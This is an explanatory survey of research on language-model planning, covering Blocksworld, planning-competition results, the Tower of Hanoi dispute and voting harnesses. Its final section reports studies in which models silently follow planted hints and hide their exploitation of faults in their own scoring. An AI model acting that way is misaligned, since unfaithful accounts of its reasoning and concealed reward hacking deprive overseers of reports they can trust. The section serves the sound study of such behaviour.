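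The model's share of the discovery is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the same problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. The October release raises a similar difficulty because OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much help they contained. A Lean check cannot resolve this, since it shows whether a proof is valid and not who first had the idea for it.

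## Planning: Blocksworld and the planning competition

A program can check a plan much more easily than experts can check a proof. It simulates the actions one by one and reports whether each was possible and whether the goal holds at the end. Planning problems are therefore a good test of whether a machine can look ahead.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end (the goal), and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before it happens and the goal holds after the last action.

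Blocksworld is one of the oldest examples of a planning problem. A robot hand moves labelled blocks around a table that has room for all of them. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. The hand holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on top.

### The Sussman anomaly

Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The goal has two parts, and a planner might try to achieve them one after the other.

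If the planner puts A on B first, it takes four actions: unstack C from A, put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. The hand then cannot move B onto C without taking A off again. Putting B on C first takes only two actions, but C is still on A, so A ends up at the bottom of the tower. To free A, the planner has to take the tower apart, which undoes the part of the goal it had just achieved.

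A planner that keeps repairing whatever it has undone does reach the goal, after 10 actions if it started with A on B and after 14 if it started with B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The first two actions prepare for A on B, the next two achieve B on C, and the last two finish A on B. Solving one part of the goal completely and then the other cannot produce this plan. Gerald Sussman described the problem in the 1970s, when several planning programs, including his own, worked on one subgoal at a time. The savings from hierarchical planning depend on being able to achieve subgoals separately, which can be impossible even with three blocks.

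Modern classical planners search through states of the whole table. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, but ten have almost 59 million, so the search needs an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. A common estimate assumes that actions never undo anything. For Sussman's problem it gives five actions, because it treats the hand as still free after lifting C, so C never has to be put down. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that an estimate of this kind ranked tasks in three domains by difficulty almost as well as the true length of the shortest plan did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93. No learned method tested in the paper came close to that correlation.

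### Approximate retrieval and the external checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has long argued that ordinary language models cannot plan. He thinks they do "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles plans in their training data, adjusted to the question. Such a plan can look right, but the model has not checked that each action is possible at that point in the plan.

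His group built PlanBench in 2022 to test this. Its best-known part has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. An obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names with unrelated words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary tasks. It solved 4.3% of the obfuscated tasks with one worked example in the prompt, and one of the 600 without an example. The best ordinary language model in the study solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld tasks, and none reached 5% on the obfuscated version.

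To test whether the strange words were just hard to read, the researchers gave GPT-4 a key for translating them back into the usual ones. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, although language models are good at translation. This was strong evidence that it relied on familiar wording.

Kambhampati's practical proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the language model with an external checker. The model proposes a plan and the checker simulates it. If an action is impossible, the checker sends the model an error message and the model tries again, until a plan passes or the budget runs out. Any plan that passes is valid, no matter how the model found it. As with a Lean proof, the guarantee covers only the formal description of the problem, which someone still has to get right. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this arrangement solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld tasks and 70%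 of tasks in a delivery domain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier findings that plans got worse when models criticised their own work, while reliable external checkers improved them.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, and the PlanBench team tested it within about a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones. In case the published obfuscated tasks had been in the training data, the team also wrote a new version with random strings for names, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1-preview was a different kind of system and called it an "approximate reasoner".

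o1-preview did much worse on longer plans. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. An apparent limit on how many tokens the model could use may have lowered this score. o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 tasks, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 of the original tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

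Later models from the same period also performed unevenly outside Blocksworld. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave nine models 93 problems from five domains. The two best, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, averaged 63.4%. All nine struggled to plan for a robot bartender that must keep its glasses clean and for a household robot that tidies up in narrow spaces.

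### Language models against competition winners

The International Planning Competition is the field's regular contest for planning programs. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on eight domains from the 2023 competition, and they later extended the study to newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in total, so that the models could not have seen the answers. Many of the tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld.

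Each language model got one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. Its prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. The validator VAL checked the language models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. The researchers then repeated the test with the names of all actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to classical planners.

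The table gives the number of tasks solved by Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planners overall, and by two language models. The second number for each language model is its score on the obfuscated tasks.

| Domain | What the plan has to do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 |
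| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with several robots | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 |
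| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 |
| Total of 360 | | 234 | 245 / 231 | 205 / 152 |

This ability is recent. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's much higher score mainly to its training in reasoning. These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan at all, because the problems were new and large, and a valid plan could run to hundreds of steps, each of which had to be possible.

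Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure. It won by 11 tasks out of 360, with one attempt at each, and the result depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. Gemini seems about as good as a leading classical planner on this mixture of domains.

The language models did best where a simple strategy works for every task in the domain. In Spanner, the worker walks down a one-way corridor to the gate, and each spanner works only once. An estimate that assumes actions never undo anything treats a used spanner as still usable, so it can guide a planner past spanners that the worker needs later. A model that finds the rule "pick up every spanner on the way" can solve tasks of any size. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 both solved all 45 Spanner tasks.

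In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often follows another well-known strategy, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This never takes more than four actions per block, and it solves the Sussman anomaly in six actions, the minimum. It avoids the conflict between subgoals without search. Gemini must still keep track of hundreds of blocks without error, which is hard but is a different skill from discovering a plan.

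Classical planners were still ahead in four domains. All three planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini solved 36. In Miconic, a lift that serves one passenger at a time will always get everyone to the right floor, so Gemini's failures probably come from losing track in very long plans. However, GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. In Rovers, the planner LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 16. Sokoban depends more on search, because a box pushed into a corner stays there and an early mistake can make the task impossible. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of those tasks and Gemini 15.

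### What random names reveal

Random names reduced the stronger models' scores less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks when the names changed, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. So meaningful names still help it somewhat, but it can mostly make up for their absence by reasoning longer.

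Another possible explanation is that Gemini recognised the original domain despite the obfuscation and recalled what it knew about it. Its written reasoning shows that it often did so. For instance, it recognised Sokoban from a grid with things to push, even though every name was a random string. Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

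Gemini's total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained the results, scores should have fallen mainly in the domains it did not recognise. Gemini may have recognised a domain without writing it down, but retrieving familiar plans is still a poor explanation for 134 valid plans written in random strings.

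Other tests show that changing the names can still lower a model's success rate. Debnath and colleagues renamed a growing share of the facts in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks and gave each version to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40% with every fact renamed, although the shortest solutions stayed the same. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. These names reduced success by over 70% in their tests, even on fairly easy tasks. This is a risk for anyone who relies on such a system where an opponent can choose the labels, but it is weaker evidence about planning ability in general, since misleading names would confuse people too.

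### Cost, guarantees and shortest plans

The classical planners in the competition study ran on one processor core and typically needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even where they solve as many tasks. A company with a stable problem and a PDDL description of it would have little reason to switch to a language model.

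A language model also gives no guarantee that its plan is valid. The study counted only plans that VAL had accepted, and without that check a user could not have told Gemini's 245 valid answers from its 115 failures. This supports Kambhampati's proposal, even though the results undermine his view that language models only retrieve. The check takes little computation and ensures that the system never outputs an invalid plan, even though the model itself is unreliable. Another approach is to have the language model write a planning program once and then run that program on every task in the domain. Chen, Zenn and colleagues tried this in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) and found the programs competitive with classical planners on easy domains.

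Such a check does not help when a task has no solution. A classical planner that searches every reachable state can prove that no plan exists, at least in small tasks. A language model can say that a task is impossible, but its answer is not a proof. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small Blocksworld tasks impossible, o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan, which could not work, for 54. When the names in the tasks were replaced with random ones, it also declared 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible.

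Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026 in a test of four models, at least one of them small and old. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan before acting, but the models recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. When they had to act one step at a time, the best result fell to 40%. Acting step by step was not a harder problem, because an agent could have asked for the full description, written the same plan and carried it out. Most failures came from attempting impossible actions, and the agents rarely looked at the current state before changing it.

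The competition study did not require the shortest plan. Finding it is a harder problem, on which Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners "still hold a decisive advantage". But for Blocksworld, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro stays close to the shortest possible plan on tasks so large that classical planners fail.

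Their detailed results are less impressive. In one set of tasks, where the model had to gather up to 220 blocks from different towers, it found a valid plan about 58% of the time but a shortest plan only 21% of the time. These tasks were designed to make shortest plans easy to find. Each tower contained at most one block named in the goal, so the shortest plan was to uncover each of these blocks in turn and stack it. When the researchers put two such blocks in each tower, so that the parts of the goal interfered, the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The planners had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the competition study. The experiment shows that Gemini can apply an efficient strategy to large tasks, but not that it can find shortest plans when that requires search.

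### One planning ability or two?

A total score can hide which parts of planning a model is good at. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines these parts separately using ACPBench-Hard, a test with eight kinds of question about planning tasks. The test has 130 questions of each kind, from 13 domains, and a program grades the answers.

The starting state of Sussman's problem illustrates several of them. One kind of question asks for every action that is possible now, which here means unstacking C from A or picking up B. Another asks what changes after an action. If the hand unstacks C, A becomes clear and the hand is no longer empty. A third asks for a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan, such as "the hand is holding B". Others ask for a fact that can never become true or an action that can never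 become possible. To answer those, a system has to consider every state it could reach.

Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They treated each combination of model and prompting method as a pupil sitting an exam. In the simplest version, pupil i has one ability θ_i and question j has one difficulty b_j. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ_i − b_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability increases.

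With two abilities, there are two ways to combine them. One adds them, so that a strength can make up for a weakness. The other gives each ability its own chance of success and multiplies the two:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model's first ability is 3 points above what a question requires and its second is 2 points below. Adding the margins gives a σ(1), or about 73%, chance of a correct answer, while multiplying the probabilities for each ability gives 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. The multiplying version fitted the answers best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, which suggests that a model needs both abilities at once.

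The first ability, called operational reasoning, covers what an action requires and what it changes. The second, called structural enumeration, covers which states a system can reach and which facts must be true at some point in every plan. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size and with written reasoning. Structural enumeration hardly changed with model size, and written reasoning made it slightly worse. A file-based scratchpad for recording visited states and dead ends did not help either.

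In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave a model with 27 billion parameters a complete, verified list of reachable facts. Its accuracy on questions about unreachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. The verified list made little difference on questions about landmarks or impossible actions, which are also supposed to depend on working out what is reachable.

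The comparison between one ability and two also calls for caution because it uses only 27 combinations of model and prompt, and adding the second ability raised the accuracy of predictions on unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The models almost always got the hardest questions wrong, which leaves little room to detect improvement. The division is also untidy, because listing all possible actions counts as operational yet seems to demand more of the second ability than the landmark questions do.

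The largest limitation is the choice of models, which were all open and had at most 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger or differently trained models may behave differently. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, came well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition study. A flat line up to 27 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about the strongest systems.

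The competition results give mixed evidence on whether these models still have the weakness. A model that follows a good general strategy does not need to list the reachable states, so it could succeed in Blocksworld or Spanner even if it is bad at listing them. Gemini's lower score in Sokoban is also consistent with the weakness. Its Floortile results fit less well, because robots there cannot cross a painted tile and can trap themselves, yet Gemini solved more of those tasks than any of the three planners, at least until the names were randomized.

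For newer models, the closest evidence comes from a different kind of problem. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on puzzles about topology, the properties of shapes that survive stretching, such as whether one thing encloses another. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% on the easier planning puzzles, while people scored 99.9%. Its planning average across both difficulty levels was 49.8%, the highest in the main group of models. These puzzles do not separate the two abilities, and nobody can infer a score on the competition's PDDL tasks from them. Still, a model that had solved nearly all of FrontierMath failed some planning puzzles that almost everyone solves.

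## Carrying out long plans: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is a small hierarchical plan. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the player can divide it the same way until only one disk is left to move. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

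Unlike the subgoals in Sussman's three-block problem, these subgoals never interfere with one another. The player can also follow a rule that needs no subgoals. If the number of disks is even, the player moves the smallest disk one peg to the right on every other move (from the third peg it goes back to the first). In between, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With this rule the player never has to look ahead, so the only difficulty is to keep going for a long time without a mistake.

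### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models on problems of increasing size. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

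The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model with the same underlying design. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, their reasoning became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning.

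They then put the recursive solution in the prompt. They expected this to help, because following a procedure should take much less work than inventing one. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

### Three objections

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the experiment was at fault, not the models. The first author was Claude Opus, a language model, and the second was Alex Lawsen of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. Its objections therefore need support from other sources, which some of them have.

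One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. Opus and Lawsen calculated that 64,000 tokens were enough for only seven or eight disks, but they assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, when the answer needed the list only once. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution takes some 10,000 tokens, and the limit starts to matter at 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. They also pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around the 40th or 50th of 255. Running out of tokens would cut the answer short, but it would not explain an illegal move that early.

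Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. The copies mostly avoided illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without making progress. The limit on output can therefore explain the failures on the tallest towers in Apple's first version, but not those at eight disks.

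The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, and Apple had counted the models' answers to these unsolvable cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues replied that their conclusion stands because the models already failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

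But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with that puzzle when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried it, and it also reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The large puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat. This keeps every actor with their own agent and gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for the model, because some actors and agents have to separate and the solver must work out which ones.

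The third objection is that the models know the solution and can write it as a program. Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a Lua function that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although they ran only a few trials. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, made a similar point about Python, according to The Decoder. He also thought that writing less on the largest puzzles could be good judgment, because a model that expects to fail at writing out thousands of moves is right to look for another method.

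Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher who sets an integral wants to see the student's working even though software could solve it. They are right that reciting a textbook program is poor evidence of insight, but it shows that the models already had the plan. This explains why giving them the plan again made no difference.

To rule out that explanation, they supplied an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. This control is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to do all the searching.

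### How errors compound

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that a model which writes one token after another is bound to go wrong in long answers. If the chance of an error at each token is e, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same calculation works for moves:

| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
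|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | practically 0 |
| 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 35% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move produces a sudden collapse in accuracy. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time.

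*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same kind, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain puzzle size. The paper argues that a model with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to brittle shortcuts. But it also includes the compounding formula and notes that this leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that applied the right algorithm with occasional slips would collapse too, so the shape of the accuracy curve cannot distinguish it from a model that relies on shortcuts.

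LeCun's calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors are independent and never corrected. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors fit the data badly. In their account, small inaccuracies in how the network attends to earlier tokens add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the amount of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It predicts that accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls as a power of the length, more slowly than an exponential. The formula fitted most results from three models on eight repetitive tasks, though it failed completely in one case. They offer this account as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

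The most important assumption is that nobody corrects errors. It is reasonable for a list of moves, where one illegal move spoils everything after it, but much less so for a proof, because a reasoning model can notice that an approach has failed, start again and leave the failed attempt out of its answer.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, ordinary language model. They made a separate request for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and the rule about the smallest disk, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. Software then passed that position to the next request, which contained none of the earlier history.

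For every move, the software asked the model at least three times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p and that, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a system that takes one answer per move has practically no chance of finishing 20 disks. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need slightly more computation per move.

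The software also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten of the long answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones. Even so, one move took 18 votes to settle, because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

The designers had supplied nearly everything that could count as planning. They divided the task into single moves, wrote the rule for choosing each move into the prompt, and decided how to store the position and when to distrust an answer. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to isolate "execution" from "insight", and note that language models usually suggest the same rule when not given one. A few lines of ordinary code would have solved the puzzle with far less computation. The experiment does show that errors need not compound if something catches them at each step.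 This kind of redundancy is an old idea in communications and computer memory, and here the harness supplies it while the model stays the same.

### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting only works if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a model is right 40% of the time at some step and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage further.

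Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping. They gave the models a strategy that never leads to a dead end and asked for one move at a time. Most steps had almost no errors, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour, o4-mini, a small reasoning model, was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. It usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, for example by leaving out one red piece from a long row of identical ones. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

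The LEAD method first asks the model for several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any prediction that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. This helps because a model may miscopy a board when it starts from that position but get it right when it reaches the position from an earlier one. With 13 pieces of each colour, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts, compared with none when each prediction could start only from the current position.

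LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with fewer than half a million for single steps without voting. It makes errors less likely but cannot recover from them, because once it has accepted a wrong move, it rejects every prediction that conflicts with that move. On the larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make any number of moves before restarting than when it made one at a time, because after one correct move it tended to stay correct.

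### Finding a plan and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi tests execution almost entirely. A model that can write a correct program for 15 disks but makes an illegal move 50 moves into an eight-disk solution has a plan but carries it out unreliably. Apple's results on this puzzle therefore suggest that the models are unreliable, not that they are incapable. Neither those results nor the million-move result is good evidence about whether models can find plans. River Crossing with five pairs and a boat for three is better evidence, because its solution is short but hard to find.

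Outside puzzles, it is harder to separate the ability to make a plan from the ability to carry it out. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated scientific investigations, in which they have a limited budget, see only recent events and keep a small notebook. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short investigations, but only 8 of the 14 that had eight stages. A solver that the designers had scripted in advance completed 13 of those 14. With so few cases, part of the gap may be due to chance. An agent has to decide what to investigate and what to write down for later, when it can no longer repeat a measurement, so it could fail because its plan was bad or because it lost track of a good plan.

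In such tasks the model isn't given a list of steps. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to work without one, using the multiplication problems that earlier models had failed to solve. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and copies of the model voted on both the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But schoolbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, so the model probably had good proposals to choose from. In a research project it may not, and voting will select a bad way to divide the work if most copies choose it.

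## Inside the models: written steps and hidden plans

A correct proof or a valid plan can be found in many ways, so anyone who judges reasoning by process has to examine more than the result. In a reasoning model, they can examine the steps it writes out in words and its latent representations, the long lists of numbers it computes with inside the network. The words are much easier to study, but they are good evidence about the process only if the answer depends on them in the way a reader would assume.

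### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested whether the steps need to relate to the problem at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it (a trace) and the resulting path. The search algorithm was A*, which always picks the cell with the lowest value of f = g + h to explore next. Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. For a cell four steps from the start, with the goal three cells to the right and two up, f = 4 + 5 = 9. The trace lists each cell that A* considers and each one it finishes with, so a program can check every line, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

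The researchers trained other models on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze but kept its own correct path. Every model was trained on 500,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that each model solved. The caves in the last column are open spaces carved out by a random walk, and no model had seen them in training.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | New mazes of the same kind | Caves |
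|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces, whose steps were irrelevant to the problem, never wrote a valid search, but they did better on every test than the models trained on correct traces. On mazes without loops, training on irrelevant steps raised the success rate from 10% to 83%. Written steps can therefore improve a model's results even when they don't describe a valid way to solve the problem.

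The models that learned from correct traces mostly reproduced the search. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of their correct paths followed a fully valid trace. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the model solved only 16%, and about half of those solutions followed a valid trace. One bad line invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens, so compounding errors probably explain some of the drop in valid traces. Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces. On mazes with random walls, it raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

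Trace length was also a poor guide to problem difficulty. For a model trained on correct traces, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of A*'s search was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind. On 100 empty grids, where the path is trivial, the model solved five and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

An irrelevant trace might help because every extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in 2024 that transformers can learn to use rows of meaningless dots this way on some problems. The benefit should be limited, because the theorems about chain of thought depend on a model reading back the results it has written down, and a trace from the wrong maze contains no such results. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest instead that the tokens work like additions to the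 prompt that happen to make a right answer more likely. They also found that a mixture of correct and swapped traces was worse than either kind alone, so the consistency of the traces may matter more than their content.

These networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes. The group got similar results when it fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model, but training a model to imitate search records is still very different from training a large reasoning model. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), the group accepts that written steps may sometimes have a meaning people can follow, but argues that users can't rely on the steps because they don't have to have one.

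### Hints that the model does not mention

Researchers can test a large model's written steps by changing something in the question and checking whether the steps mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out the simple picture in which the question shapes the steps and the steps alone determine the answer.

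*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version of the test. The tester records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again with an opening line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and testers usually call the chain of thought unfaithful if it leaves the hint out. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested several kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned to exploit faults in their own scoring almost never mentioned it.

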